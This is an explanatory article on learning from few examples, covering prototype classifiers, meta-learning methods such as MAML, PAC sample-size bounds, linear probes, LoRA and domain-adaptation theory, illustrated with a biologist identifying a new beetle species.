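# Learning from very few examples: one-shot, few-shot and transfer learning, hyperdimensional computing, and the limits of testing them

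## What makes learning from a few examples possible

In few-shot learning, a machine learning system learns a new class, rule or task from very few labelled examples, often five or fewer per class. A labelled example is an input paired with its correct answer, such as a photograph with the name of the species in it. Most of the well-known successes of machine learning came instead from training a system on thousands or millions of labelled examples of one task. That approach fails where examples are naturally rare or expensive to label. *Generalizing from a Few Examples* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019), a survey of the field, gives the example of drug discovery. A new molecule has hardly any clinical record, so a program that predicts its toxicity has to rely on a few assays of that molecule and many of similar ones.

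### One beetle, five photographs

Suppose a biologist finds a beetle that her identification software does not cover. She has five labelled pictures of it and five of each of nineteen similar species, and she wants software that can identify all twenty species in new pictures. This is a 20-way 5-shot task. In general, an N-way K-shot task has N classes and K labelled examples of each. Her hundred labelled pictures form the support set, from which the system learns the task. The query set contains further pictures used to score the system's answers. The two sets must not share any pictures.

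She would start with a pre-trained network. A neural network turns an input into an output through a long chain of arithmetic, and training sets the adjustable numbers in that chain, called weights. Pre-training is earlier training on large general data, and people reuse the result for a new task. Gu, Stevens and colleagues (2025) pre-trained an image network, BioCLIP 2, on 214 million pictures of living things from about 952,000 species and other taxonomic groups. For any photograph, the network computes a list of 768 numbers, called features. Training, rather than a person, determined what each feature measures, by adjusting the weights so that pictures of the same species get more similar lists.

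Using such a network takes the least computation when its weights are left unchanged. *BioCLIP* (2023), the paper on the predecessor network, describes the usual test: draw K random photographs of each class, compute their features, average them within each class, and assign each query photograph to the class with the nearest average, called a prototype. The researchers ran every experiment five times with different random draws and reported the mean, which is sensible because one odd photograph can shift a prototype a long way. The biologist could also fine-tune the network, which means training its weights further on her hundred pictures. This can fit the network more closely to her beetles, but it uses very few pictures to set a great many adjustable numbers.

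The settings are named for the number of labelled examples available. One-shot learning uses one per class, and few-shot learning uses a handful. Many-shot learning uses dozens to thousands, which the user places in a language model's prompt. Zero-shot learning uses none, so the model needs another source of information about each class. BioCLIP 2 uses the class's name. It was pre-trained on pictures paired with written species names and classifications, so it can compare a photograph directly with a name. Gu and colleagues report that, averaged over ten tests of species recognition, it gave 55.6% correct answers with the name alone, 64.1% with one photograph per class and 78.3% with five. Random guessing would score 2.2%.

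More examples do not always help. On a test of rare species, accuracy was 76.8% with the name alone, 59.5% with one photograph and 77.2% with five. A single photograph may show a juvenile or a bad angle, while the name draws on whatever the network learned about it in pre-training. Gu and colleagues removed exact and near copies of the test images from the training data, but other photographs of the same species remained, so a species can be new to the classifier yet familiar to the pre-trained network it uses.

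Transfer learning is a broader term. It covers any reuse of what a system learned on a source task with plentiful data for a target task with less, though the target may still have thousands of examples. Surveys disagree on how it relates to few-shot learning. Wang and colleagues treat transfer as one of the tools of few-shot learning. *Toward Green and Human-Like Artificial Intelligence* (Tsoumplekas, Li and colleagues, 2024) separates the two, describing transfer as going from one source task to one target task and few-shot learning as extracting what many small tasks have in common. By Wang and colleagues' usage, the biologist with her prototypes is doing both.

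### Where the idea comes from

Transfer learning and one-shot learning are both older than today's large networks. In 1976 Stevo Bozinovski and Ante Fulgosi published a mathematical model of transfer in the training of a perceptron, an early form of neural network. In 1981 Bozinovski used images of letters to show that earlier training can help or harm later learning. One-shot learning took shape in the 2000s, when Li Fei-Fei, Rob Fergus and Pietro Perona taught a program object categories from as few as one image each. They represented what previously learned categories had in common as a probability distribution over possible models of a category, then updated that distribution with the new image. Tsoumplekas and colleagues trace the more general aim of using old knowledge to adapt to new tasks back to work from the 1980s.

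### Why five photographs settle so little

Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, treats learning as using examples to select one rule from a set of candidates, each of which maps an input to an answer. He compares this to choosing an archer for a competition by having every candidate shoot a single arrow. If there are enough poor archers, one of them will probably hit the centre by luck and be chosen.

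Five examples alone cannot identify the right rule among many candidates. Suppose the question is whether a picture shows the new beetle, and there are 2 to the power 20 candidate rules, about a million, for answering it. Five pictures can be labelled yes or no in only 32 ways, so the rules fall into at most 32 groups whose members agree on all five pictures. At least one group contains 32,768 rules or more. The five pictures cannot distinguish between rules in the same group, even though those rules may disagree about a sixth picture. A modern network has millions of weights, so the number of settings that fit five pictures perfectly is too large to count in practice.

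A program can fit its examples perfectly without learning anything. In Seldin's example, a program has to predict from a student's ID number whether the student was born on an even or an odd day of the month. The candidate rules include every possible assignment of "even" and "odd" to the 2n students, and the program is given the answers for n randomly drawn ones. Some rule always fits those answers exactly. But at least half of the students are unseen, and on them the rule's predictions are no better than chance, so its expected error over all the students is at least one quarter. Wang and colleagues treat this as the central problem of few-shot learning, because how well a rule fits a few examples doesn't reliably show how well it works in general.

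Several rules can fit the examples equally well, so a method that returns a single rule has to choose among them using a prior, meaning whatever it assumes before it sees the support set. Even a method that compares new pictures with stored ones has a prior, because its measure of distance determines which pictures count as similar. *Deep transfer learning for image classification* (2022) lists the usual ways to introduce a prior. Engineers can add data, such as mirrored copies of the beetle photographs, on the assumption that a mirrored beetle belongs to the same species. They can also restrict the candidate rules through the design of the network, or start the search from pre-trained weights.

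Gu and colleagues' tests of BioCLIP 2 give an idea of how much the prior contributes. They ran the same tests on CLIP, a general network for images and text that has the same architecture and whose weights were the starting point for BioCLIP 2's training. With five photographs per class, average accuracy was 58.3% with CLIP's features and 78.3% with BioCLIP 2's. BioCLIP 2 reached 64.1% with only one photograph per class, so on this average, pre-training on organisms helped more than four extra photographs per class. The advantage depends on the subject. On plankton, five photographs per class gave 50.5% with BioCLIP 2 and 48.2% with CLIP, so the extra 214 million pictures added only 2.3 percentage points there.

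### How many examples a rule needs

A classical result puts numbers on this. *Occam's Razor and PAC Learning* (2014) gives it for a learner that fits all its examples perfectly (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"):

m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

Here m is the number of labelled examples and |H| is the number of candidate rules, one of which must be correct. The tolerated error rate on new cases is ε, and δ is the probability of ending up with a rule that exceeds it.

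The proof is short and uses the same argument as *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011). A rule is bad if it errs on more than a fraction ε of new cases. A bad rule gets a random example right with probability at most 1 − ε, so it gets m independent examples all right with probability at most (1 − ε)^m. There are at most |H| bad rules, so the chance that any of them gets every example right is at most |H|(1 − ε)^m, which is at most |H|e^(−εm). Setting this last bound equal to δ and solving for m gives the formula.

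With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the learner must make at most 10% errors with 95% confidence. To choose among about a million candidate rules (2 to the power 20), it needs 169 examples if it can fit them perfectly. If it cannot, it needs more. Seldin's more general bound limits how far the true error can exceed the error on the examples, and holding that gap to 0.1 for the same rules takes 843 examples.

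A prior that favors the right rule reduces the number of examples needed. Seldin treats δ, the allowed probability of an unlucky sample, as a budget. The formula above divides it evenly among all the rules, but a learner may give some rules larger shares, provided that the shares add up to no more than one and the learner sets them before seeing the examples. Seldin proves this for the more general bound. The same division works in the perfect-fit argument, where a rule with share π needs ln(1/π) in place of ln|H|. If the prior gives the right rule probability one half, ln|H| becomes ln 2, and 37 examples suffice instead of 169.

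At a tolerated error of 10%, a rule takes about thirty examples to learn, plus about seven for each halving of its share. With a million equal candidates, each share has been halved about twenty times, so the right rule needs 169 examples. A wrong guess adds few examples. If half the total share goes to a wrong rule and the other million rules split the rest equally, the right rule needs 176, seven more than with no preference.

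The formula also shows why a network's size is a poor guide to how many examples it needs. A small network with one million weights of 16 bits each has 2 to the power 16 million possible settings, and if all of them counted equally, the formula would require about 111 million examples. But *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (2022) explains that a prior favouring the rules that turn out to fit the data can keep the required number small, however many rules there are. The paper uses a prior that favours rules with short compressed descriptions, which is a formal version of Occam's razor.

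When there is only one candidate rule, chosen in advance, ln|H| is zero and there is nothing left to learn, but the formula still requires about thirty examples (29, if one solves 0.9^m = 0.05 exactly). Those examples serve only to check the rule's accuracy, and no prior reduces their number. Five examples are nearly worthless for this purpose, because a fixed rule that errs 45% of the time still gets all five right about once in twenty tries.

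A good prior can therefore make one example enough to find the right rule, but showing that the rule is right takes more data. Suppose pre-training has narrowed the biologist's problem to two plausible rules: the new beetle differs from its nearest relative by its spotted wing cases, or by its red legs. One photograph of the new species, with spots and black legs, rules out the second. If one of these rules is correct, she has now found it from a single example. But the photograph would look the same if the real difference lay in the antennae and both rules were wrong. To check for that, she needs fresh labelled beetles, about thirty of them by the standard above.

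The network's record on earlier species is also evidence, to the extent that her task resembles the earlier ones. But with five photographs per class, BioCLIP 2 scored 89.3% on one of the insect sets that Gu and colleagues used and 44.3% on another. Until she tests the software on the beetles from her valley, she has no good way of knowing which set they resemble more.

All these numbers also depend on the examples being independent and coming from the same distribution as the cases met in use. Seldin warns that the results do not hold otherwise, as when a language model trained on *The Wall Street Journal* is applied to Twitter. In the biologist's case, five frames of one beetle taken within a minute are close to a single example. If her thirty test pictures show pinned museum specimens but the software will be used on live beetles on bark, the formula gives no guarantee for the live ones,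 and more pictures of pinned specimens would not change that.

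## Classifiers designed for one to five examples per class

The biologist who averages photographs of her beetles relies on a network pre-trained for general use. Between about 2015 and 2020, many researchers hoped to do better by training networks specifically for tasks with one to five labelled examples per class. They expected a network trained on thousands of these small tasks to handle a new one better than a network trained to recognise a fixed list of objects. The work produced several influential methods. It also started a dispute about whether the special training was necessary, because plain transfer learning did about as well when carefully implemented.

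### Comparing a new picture with the labelled ones

A Siamese network takes two pictures, computes features for both with the same weights, and scores how likely they are to show the same class. Gregory Koch, Richard Zemel and Ruslan Salakhutdinov used one for one-shot image recognition in 2015. The network is trained on pairs of pictures from classes with plenty of labelled data. Because any two pictures can be compared this way, the trained network also works on classes absent from training. To classify a new picture, the system compares its features with those of each labelled picture and gives it the label of the closest one.

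*Matching Networks for One Shot Learning* (Vinyals, Blundell and colleagues, 2016) tested this approach on Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, with each character drawn by 20 people. Every method received one drawing of each of 20 new characters and had to label further drawings of them. Comparing raw pixels gave 26.7% accuracy, against 5% for guessing. Features from an ordinary classifier, trained to name the characters in the training set, gave 69.5%, and the Siamese network gave 88.0%.

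A Siamese network trains on pairs, but in this test it has to choose among twenty classes. Vinyals and colleagues removed the mismatch with Matching Networks, which use the whole support set at once. For a query x and support examples x₁, x₂ and so on, with labels y₁, y₂ and so on, the prediction is a weighted average of the labels:

prediction = Σ a(x, xᵢ) yᵢ

Each label is a list with a 1 for the right class and a 0 for every other class, so the weighted average gives a probability for each class. To compute the weight a(x, xᵢ), the system first measures how similar the two pictures' features are by taking the cosine of the angle between their feature lists. It then applies softmax, which exponentiates the cosine and divides the result by the sum of the exponentiated cosines for all support examples, so the weights are positive and add up to one.

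Training consists of small tasks called episodes. For each episode, the program picks a few classes from the training data, say cats and dogs, and draws a small support set and a separate batch of query pictures from those classes. The network labels the queries by comparing them with the support set, and training adjusts its weights to make the correct labels more probable. The next episode might contain trucks and violins. Because the classes keep changing, the network does best over many episodes if its features make comparison easy for any classes. Researchers call this kind of training meta-learning, or learning to learn.

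On the 20-character test, Matching Networks reached 93.8% accuracy with one drawing per class. With five, Matching Networks reached 98.5% and the Siamese network 96.5%, a smaller gap than with one drawing.

Vinyals and colleagues also tested on photographs from ImageNet, a very large labelled collection, in tasks with five classes and one example of each. On 118 random classes held out of training, the features of an ordinary ImageNet classifier gave 87.6% accuracy and Matching Networks gave 93.2%. When all 118 dog classes were held out instead, the ordinary features gave 59.8%. A network trained without dog classes may well lack the features that separate a terrier from a spaniel. Vinyals and colleagues expected their own method to fail too if the new tasks differed too much from the training tasks.

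Few-shot experiments on the full ImageNet collection require a lot of computation, so researchers created miniImageNet, which has 100 classes and 600 small photographs of each. It became a standard test for few-shot methods, usually with five classes per task, so random guessing gives 20% accuracy.

### Prototypes, and what one stray example does to them

Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017), in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*, made one comparison per class instead of one per example. Their system measures the squared distance dₖ from the query to the prototype of each class k. A softmax over the negative distances gives the probabilities:

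p(k) = exp(−dₖ) / Σⱼ exp(−dⱼ)

Training again runs in episodes. (Hyperdimensional computing also represents a class by combining its examples into one vector, though without this kind of network training.)

With two features per picture, class A might have examples at (1,0) and (3,0), so its prototype is (2,0). Class B might have examples at (0,4) and (0,6), so its prototype is (0,5). A query at (1,2) has a squared distance of 1² + 2² = 5 to A's prototype and 1² + 3² = 10 to B's. The probability of A is therefore e⁻⁵ / (e⁻⁵ + e⁻¹⁰), or about 0.99.

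If (3,0) is replaced by a stray example at (9,0), perhaps a blurred or mislabelled photograph, A's prototype moves to (5,0) and its squared distance from the query rises to 4² + 2² = 20. The squared distance to B is still 10, so the classifier now chooses B, with a probability above 0.9999. One bad example has changed the answer and made the classifier more confident than it was before.

A stray example moves the prototype less when the class has more examples. The stray here lies 6 units from the example it replaced, so with K examples it moves the prototype by 6/K units. If A had five examples that also averaged (2,0), and one of them moved 6 units in the same direction, the prototype would move to (3.2, 0). Its squared distance from the query would be 8.84, and the classifier would still choose A, with a probability of about 0.76.

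Matching Networks weight the examples individually. If this is done with weights based on squared distance, A gets a probability of 0.73 both before and after the change, because its nearest example, at (1,0), supplies nearly all of its weight and the stray is too far away to matter. But a mislabelled example very close to the query can determine the answer by itself.

The cosine similarity that Vinyals and colleagues used assigns the query to B with a probability of 0.61, even without a stray example. It compares only the points' directions from the origin, and (1,2) is closer in direction to B's examples than to A's. The choice of measure therefore changes the answer for the same five points, and training shapes the features to suit the chosen measure.

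Snell and colleagues also showed that the nearest-prototype rule draws straight boundaries between classes. The squared distance from features f to a prototype c expands to f·f − 2c·f + c·c. The term f·f is the same for every class, so it doesn't affect the choice and can be dropped, which gives each class the linear score 2c·f − c·c. For a point (u,v) in the example, A's score is 4u − 4 and B's is 10v − 25. At the query the scores are 0 and −5, the same gap of 5 as before. Any more complicated separation of the classes has to come from the network that computes the features.

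On miniImageNet, Snell and colleagues reported 49.4% accuracy with one example per class and 68.2% with five. Matching Networks had scored 43.6% and 55.3% on the same classes. With one example per class, the prototype is that example, so the two methods are identical if they use the same distance. The one-shot gain must therefore come from other choices. Snell and colleagues found that squared Euclidean distance worked much better than cosine distance. They also found that it helped to train on episodes with more classes than the test, and they used thirty-class episodes to prepare for five-class, one-shot tests. Vinyals and colleagues had argued that training conditions should match test conditions, but Snell and colleagues suggested harder episodes force the network to make finer distinctions.

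These scores are all averages over hundreds of random tasks, so a user can't tell from them what accuracy to expect on a particular task.

### A starting point for fine-tuning

Comparison methods do not change the network's weights for a new task. *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (Finn, Abbeel and Levine, 2017) introduced MAML, which instead prepares the weights for fine-tuning. MAML works with any model that learns by gradient descent, which changes the weights in small steps, each in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. The loss is a number that measures how wrong the model's outputs are.

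MAML nests one training process inside another. The inner update begins at the shared starting weights θ and adapts them to task i with its support set:

θᵢ′ = θ − α ∇L(support setᵢ; θ)

Here ∇L is the gradient of the loss, which points in the direction of steepest increase, and α is the step size. The outer update computes the loss of the adapted weights on the query sets and moves the starting weights so as to reduce it:

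θ ← θ − β ∇ Σᵢ L(query setᵢ; θᵢ′)

The outer update takes the gradient with respect to θ, the weights before adaptation, and uses a second step size, β. After each round, the program discards the adapted weights and keeps θ. To apply the trained model to a new task, a user runs the inner update on that task's support set.

Because the outer update counts the loss after adaptation, a good starting point can perform badly before adaptation. In an invented example with one weight and two tasks, task 1 has loss θ² and task 2 has loss 0.1(θ − 10)², with the same loss for support and query. Ordinary training on both tasks together ends at about θ = 0.9. From there, an inner step with α = 0.5 solves task 1 completely but only reduces the loss on task 2 from 8.3 to 6.7. MAML would set the starting point at θ = 10, where task 2 is already solved. The loss on task 1 is then 100, but one step reduces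 it to zero. The starting point thus already includes what the model would learn too slowly from a few examples.

Finn and colleagues showed something similar with sine waves. Each task was a curve with its own height and horizontal shift, and the network had to predict the curve from a few points on it. A network given ordinary pre-training on all the curves together received contradictory targets for the same input, and it fitted the curve badly after fine-tuning on a handful of points. The MAML network could adapt with five points. Even when all the points lay in one half of the range, it predicted the curve in the other half, because its training had prepared it to fit waves.

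On miniImageNet, MAML scored 48.7% with one example per class, about the same as Prototypical Networks, and 63.1% with five, which was lower than theirs. MAML's main advantage was its generality. Finn and colleagues also used it to train simulated robots that adapted to a new running speed or direction within a few update steps. Its main drawback was the computation needed for the outer update, which takes the gradient of a gradient. A version that omits the second derivatives scored practically the same, 48.1% and 63.2%, and made the network's computation about a third faster.

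### Omniglot and learning like a person

People can often recognise a new character after seeing it once. Brenden Lake, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Joshua Tenenbaum, who created Omniglot, wanted to compare machines with people on this ability. Their 2015 paper, *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction*, presented a model called Bayesian Program Learning. In the one-shot classification task, a person or program gets one drawing of each of 20 new characters from the same alphabet and has to say which character another drawing shows.

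The model's prior is much more specific than a measure of distance. The model represents each character as a simple program that draws it stroke by stroke. Given a single drawing, it searches for programs, balancing how plausible each one was beforehand against how closely it reproduces the drawing. Two drawings can differ in many pixels and still fit the same program. On the classification task, the model did as well as people and better than the deep learning systems of the time. It could also produce new drawings, which in many cases were indistinguishable from people's in the researchers' tests.

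This is good evidence that one example can be enough with the right prior, but weaker evidence about learning from one example in general. People make characters with pen strokes, so the designers could build that process into the model, and Omniglot even includes the pen movements behind each drawing, whereas nobody has a comparable model of how beetles are formed.

Later scores on Omniglot are hard to compare with the 2015 result. Prototypical Networks reached 96.0% with one drawing of each of 20 characters, and MAML reached 95.8%, but these tests mixed characters from different alphabets, as Vinyals and colleagues had done. *A Relational Model for One-Shot Classification* (2021) points out that most published work uses this version, and that it is easier because characters from different alphabets look less alike. The later researchers also added rotated copies of the characters as extra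 classes, which gave the networks more to train on.

Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum, who created Omniglot, raised the same objection in *The Omniglot challenge* (2019). They reviewed three years of work and found notable progress on one-shot classification, though on splits and procedures that made the task easier. Researchers had made less progress on the challenge's four other tasks, which require abilities such as drawing new examples and breaking a character into its parts. Lake and colleagues concluded that the recent methods were still far from learning concepts as people do.

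### Was the special training necessary?

In 2019 and 2020, several groups tested whether episodes and learned starting points explained the results. In *A Closer Look at Few-shot Classification* (2019), Chen, Wang and colleagues rebuilt four methods under the same conditions: Matching Networks, Prototypical Networks, MAML, and Relation Networks, which use a small trained network in place of a fixed distance. They compared these with plain transfer learning. Their baseline trains a network to classify all the training classes, freezes it, and fits a new linear classifier to the support set. A variant, Baseline++, uses cosine similarity in the classifier.

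Earlier comparisons had badly underestimated the baseline. Its published accuracy on miniImageNet with five examples per class was 51.0%. Chen and colleagues got 54.5% when they repeated the test, and 62.5% when they added cropped, mirrored and recoloured copies of the training pictures. MAML scored 62.7% in the same set-up. With one example per class, the plain baseline still trailed MAML, 42.1% to 46.5%, but Baseline++ reached 48.2%.

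They then tested how well networks trained on the general objects of miniImageNet could distinguish bird species. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with five classes and five examples of each.

| Method | Objects to new objects (small network) | Objects to birds (18-layer network) |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 62.5 | 65.6 |
| Baseline++ | 66.4 | 62.0 |
| Matching Networks | 63.5 | 53.1 |
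| Prototypical Networks | 64.2 | 62.0 |
| Relation Networks | 66.6 | 57.7 |
| MAML | 62.7 | 51.3 |

The two columns come from different networks, so methods are best compared within a column. On new objects, all six methods score within about four points of each other. On birds, the plain baseline beats every specialised method, including MAML by 14 points.

Chen and colleagues attributed this to the training episodes, which all came from one dataset. The specialised methods were therefore never trained to adapt to a very different dataset, while the baseline fits a new classifier to whatever examples it receives. In a further experiment, they let MAML take 100 update steps on the support set instead of a few, and they fitted a new classifier on the features of Matching Networks. Both methods improved considerably on birds, so at least part of the deficit came from too little adaptation at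 test time, and the features themselves may have been reasonable.

In *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?* (2019), Raghu, Raghu and colleagues investigated what MAML's inner update changes. The update could change features throughout the network, or it could reuse them and change only the last layer, which maps features to classes. They trained networks with ordinary MAML, then froze every layer except the last during adaptation. On miniImageNet, accuracy fell from 46.9% to 46.3% with one example per class and from 63.1% to 61.0% with five. They also compared each layer's output before and after the inner update, on a similarity scale where 1 means identical. The feature layers scored above 0.9 and the last layer below 0.5.

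The method reached 48.0% and 62.2% accuracy even when the last layer was discarded after training and queries were classified by their cosine similarity to the support examples, as in the simplest Matching Networks. It was designed for rapid fine-tuning, but on this test it worked mostly because it had produced good features.

The same experiments also offer some support for special training, even if features are what matter, because MAML seemed to produce better features than ordinary classification training. Raghu and colleagues trained the same small network in several ways and classified by cosine similarity each time. With five examples per class, accuracy was 61.5% with features from MAML, 54.4% with features from ordinary classification training, and 43.2% with random untrained weights.

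This is hard to reconcile with Chen and colleagues' results, where ordinary training nearly caught up. Differences in implementation may explain some of the discrepancy. The 54.4% is almost the same as the 54.5% that Chen and colleagues got from their baseline without altered copies of the pictures. But the two groups also used different classifiers on top of the features, so the match could be a coincidence.

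Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Few-Shot Image Classification*, tested a stronger version of ordinary training. They merged all the training tasks into one large classification problem, trained a 12-layer network on it, and froze the network. For each new task, they fitted a linear probe to the features of the support set, using logistic regression, a standard linear classifier. On miniImageNet, this scored 62.0% with one example per class and 79.6% with five. MetaOptNet, a leading specialised method that used the same type of network, scored about the same, with 62.6% and 78.6%.

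The linear probe did better on tieredImageNet, a larger test whose training and test classes come from different broad categories. It scored 69.7% there with one example per class, against 66.0% for MetaOptNet. Tian and colleagues gained another two or three points on miniImageNet by training a second network of the same design to reproduce the first network's probabilities as well as the true labels. Those probabilities contain information that a label lacks, for example that a goat looks more like a horse than like an aeroplane.

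They also trained a network on ImageNet alone and tested it on Meta-Dataset, a collection of ten image sets that includes fungi, traffic signs and sketches. Their linear probe averaged 68.0% across the ten sets. The best earlier results on each set, drawn from seven methods, averaged 60.9%. The linear probe did better on every set except aircraft, where it scored 63.1% against 68.7%.

The choice of classifier applied to the features mattered more as the number of examples per class increased. With one example per class, logistic regression performed about as well as copying the nearest example's label, provided that all feature vectors were scaled to the same length, because a single example leaves little to do except compare. With five examples per class, logistic regression was clearly better, scoring 78.3% against 70.0% in one comparison on miniImageNet without this scaling.

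Tian and colleagues explained that such a simple method worked because every class in these image tests is distinct from every other, even across tasks, so the small tasks can be merged into one big one. A network that can separate all the training classes at once must have learned features that separate any five of them. The sine-wave tasks can't be merged this way, because the same input needs a different output on each curve. The simulated robot tasks can't be either, because the robots have to run forwards in one task and backwards in another. Tian and colleagues therefore did not extend their conclusion to all meta-learning, and thought that MAML might still be preferable in areas such as reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards.

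*Meta-ticket* (2022) discusses BOIL, a variant of MAML that adapts the feature layers to each task and leaves the last layer fixed. BOIL outperforms ordinary MAML when the test data come from a different dataset, and it also outperforms the variant that adapts only the last layer. So reusing features unchanged may be enough only for tasks close to the training data.

Luo, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at Few-shot Classification Again*, argued from their experiments that the method for training features and the method for adapting to a support set can be chosen entirely independently. If they are right, a prototype classifier does not specifically need a network trained with prototypes.

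### Prototypes on ready-made features

BioCLIP 2, the biologist's network from 2025, illustrates that separation. Gu and colleagues use prototypes much as Snell and colleagues did, but they trained the network without few-shot episodes. With five photographs per class, its features scored 20 points higher than CLIP's. That gain from pre-training is about five times the spread between the six methods Chen and colleagues tested on new objects, though the ratio is only rough because the two experiments used different images.

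Gu and colleagues did not train BioCLIP 2 with episodes, so episodic training might still improve features this good. But it was originally a way to get useful features from fairly small labelled collections. Small benchmarks such as miniImageNet provide 64 training classes, a tiny fraction of what BioCLIP 2 had. After that much pre-training, someone with five photographs per class can skip episodic training and start with an average of each class's features or a linear probe.

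Better features reduce the harm from an unusual photograph if they place it closer to the typical ones, but a mislabelled one still pulls the prototype towards another species. With five photographs per class, the biologist can at least check them all by eye.

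## Adapting a pre-trained model to a related domain

The biologist has a pre-trained network and five photographs per class, and has to decide how much of the network to change. She could leave it unchanged and train a small classifier on its features, retrain all of it, or add a small set of new weights. She can also combine the network's features for each species' name with its features for the photographs.

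Her decision depends partly on how much her task differs from what the network was trained on. A domain is a kind of input together with the correct labels for it. Photographs of pinned museum beetles form one domain and photographs of live beetles on bark form another, even if the species are the same. The source domain has plenty of labelled data, and the target domain is where people will use the system.

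### What changes and what stays fixed

A linear probe keeps all the network's weights fixed and trains only a new set of weights for each class, one per feature. A class's score is the weighted sum of a photograph's features. With BioCLIP 2's 768 features, a probe for twenty species has 15,360 weights to train.

Many settings of 15,360 weights fit a hundred photographs perfectly, so the result depends on where training starts. With CLIP or BioCLIP 2, a good starting point for each class is its text prototype, the features that the network computes from the class's name. In *A Closer Look at the Few-Shot Adaptation of Large Vision-Language Models*, Silva-Rodríguez, Hajimiri and colleagues (2023) trained linear probes on CLIP's features for eleven image collections. With one photograph per class, probes that started from random weights averaged 30.4% accuracy. The text prototypes averaged 57.7%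 without any training, and probes that started from them reached 61.3%. With sixteen photographs per class, the gap between the two kinds of probe narrowed, with 67.5% for those that started from random weights and 74.4% for those that started from text prototypes.

The same paper introduced CLAP, a linear probe with a penalty for moving a class's weights away from its text prototype. The penalty is stronger for classes whose support photographs CLIP already labels correctly from the name with high probability. CLAP averaged 62.8% with one photograph per class, 1.5 points more than without the penalty, and 74.6% with sixteen, a gain of 0.2 points. It needs no labelled examples beyond the support set. Several rival methods have hyperparameters that must be tuned for each task. When Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues used the best settings for one collection on another, some of these methods did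 up to 21% worse than a plain probe started from the text prototypes.

Full fine-tuning changes every weight in the network, including those that compute the features, so it can create features that the network lacked. On ImageNet with eight labelled photographs per class, full fine-tuning scored 69.9%, CLAP 71.8%, and using the class names alone 68.7%. The comparison slightly favours CLAP, which trained on all eight photographs, while full fine-tuning trained on four and used the other four to decide when to stop. The best of three refined versions of fine-tuning reached 71.5%, and it beat CLAP by 61.0% to 59.2% on four altered versions of ImageNet, which include sketches and deliberately difficult photographs. With so few examples, changing the whole network brought no clear gain on ordinary test pictures, though it may have helped on unusual ones.

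Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a compromise. It freezes all the original weights and adds a trainable correction to some of the network's weight matrices, the tables of numbers by which its layers multiply their inputs. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, write the adapted matrix as

W = W₀ + BA

W₀ is the original d × k matrix, B is d × r, and A is r × k. Training changes only B and A. The rank r is small, often between 1 and a few hundred. GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights, has 12,288 × 12,288 matrices, which contain about 151 million numbers each. With r = 4, B and A together contain 98,304 numbers.

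B starts at zero, so the correction BA is zero and the adapted model begins as an exact copy of the original. After training, a user can add BA to W₀ once and store the sum, which makes the adapted model as fast as the original, or keep one copy of the original and a pair of small matrices for each task. For GPT-3, Hu and colleagues reduced the storage per task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes, and the memory needed for training from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes.

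Two thin matrices cannot produce every possible correction. Hu and colleagues hypothesized that adaptation needs only a simple one, because the pre-trained model can already do most of what the new task requires. Their results on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, fit this hypothesis. Training 0.3 million weights for a model called RoBERTa gave an average score of 87.2, compared with a published score of 86.4 for fine-tuning all 125 million. But most GLUE tasks come with thousands of training examples, so this result is more about how few weights need training than how few examples are needed.

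### A language model adapted to mathematics

Transfer between neighbouring domains also works outside image recognition. *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), a study by the AI company Thinking Machines, adapted Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model with about 8 billion weights, to mathematical problems. The model wrote 32 answers to each of about 10,000 problems. Reinforcement learning then raised the probability of answers that scored above the average for their problem. LoRA reached the same peak accuracy as full fine-tuning, even at rank 1.

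The researchers had expected this from a rough estimate of how much information the training supplies. If each answer supplies one bit (right or wrong), then 10,000 problems with 32 answers each supply 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter for this model has about 3 million weights, more than enough to store them. The researchers used Llama rather than Qwen, another family of open models, because Qwen's pre-training data improves its mathematics, which makes it harder to tell what the later training adds.

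Thinking Machines also found that, in ordinary training on worked examples, LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium datasets but learned more slowly once a dataset held more information than the adapter could store. The researchers had to apply LoRA to all the layers to get these results. Hu and colleagues had adapted only the attention layers, which combine information from different positions in the text, but this did clearly worse in Thinking Machines' tests. LoRA's best learning rate was about ten times that of full fine-tuning.

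Thinking Machines found that LoRA needed about as many examples as full fine-tuning, even though it trains far fewer weights. But even the "small" datasets had about 10,000 examples, so the result may not hold for five.

### A bound on the error in the new domain

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, worked out how badly a rule that does well in one domain can do in another. For a problem with two classes, they proved that every candidate rule satisfies

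target error ≤ source error + ½d + λ

The source error is the rule's error rate on new cases from the source domain. Labelled source data are plentiful, so it is easy to estimate.

The distance d depends on the inputs in the two domains and on the set of candidate rules. Half of d is the largest difference, over all pairs of candidate rules, between how often the two rules disagree with each other in one domain and how often they disagree in the other. For example, if one rule identifies the new beetle by its spots and another by its red legs, and they disagree on 5% of museum photographs and 30% of field photographs, then ½d is at least 0.25. A change of background does not affect d if none of the candidate rules uses the background.

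The last term, λ, is the sum of the best shared rule's error rates on the two domains. The best shared rule is the candidate with the smallest such sum. If it errs on 2% of museum photographs and 3% of field photographs, λ is 0.05. With a source error of 0.04 and ½d equal to 0.25, the biologist's target error could be as high as 34%.

The proof bounds the trained rule's error in the target domain. The trained rule can err there only where the best shared rule errs or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement is at most ½d higher there than in the source domain. In the source domain, they can disagree only where at least one of them errs, so their rate of disagreement is at most the sum of their source errors. The trained rule's target error is therefore at most its source error plus ½d plus λ, the sum of the best shared rule's errors in both domains.

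The biologist can estimate d without any target labels by training a classifier to tell museum photographs from field photographs. If the classifier does no better than chance, the domains are close as far as it can detect. If it misclassifies 10% of each kind, the estimated distance is 2 × (1 − 0.1 − 0.1) = 1.6, close to the maximum of 2. This procedure tends to underestimate d, because it tests a simpler set of distinctions than the bound requires and may not find the best classifier even for those.

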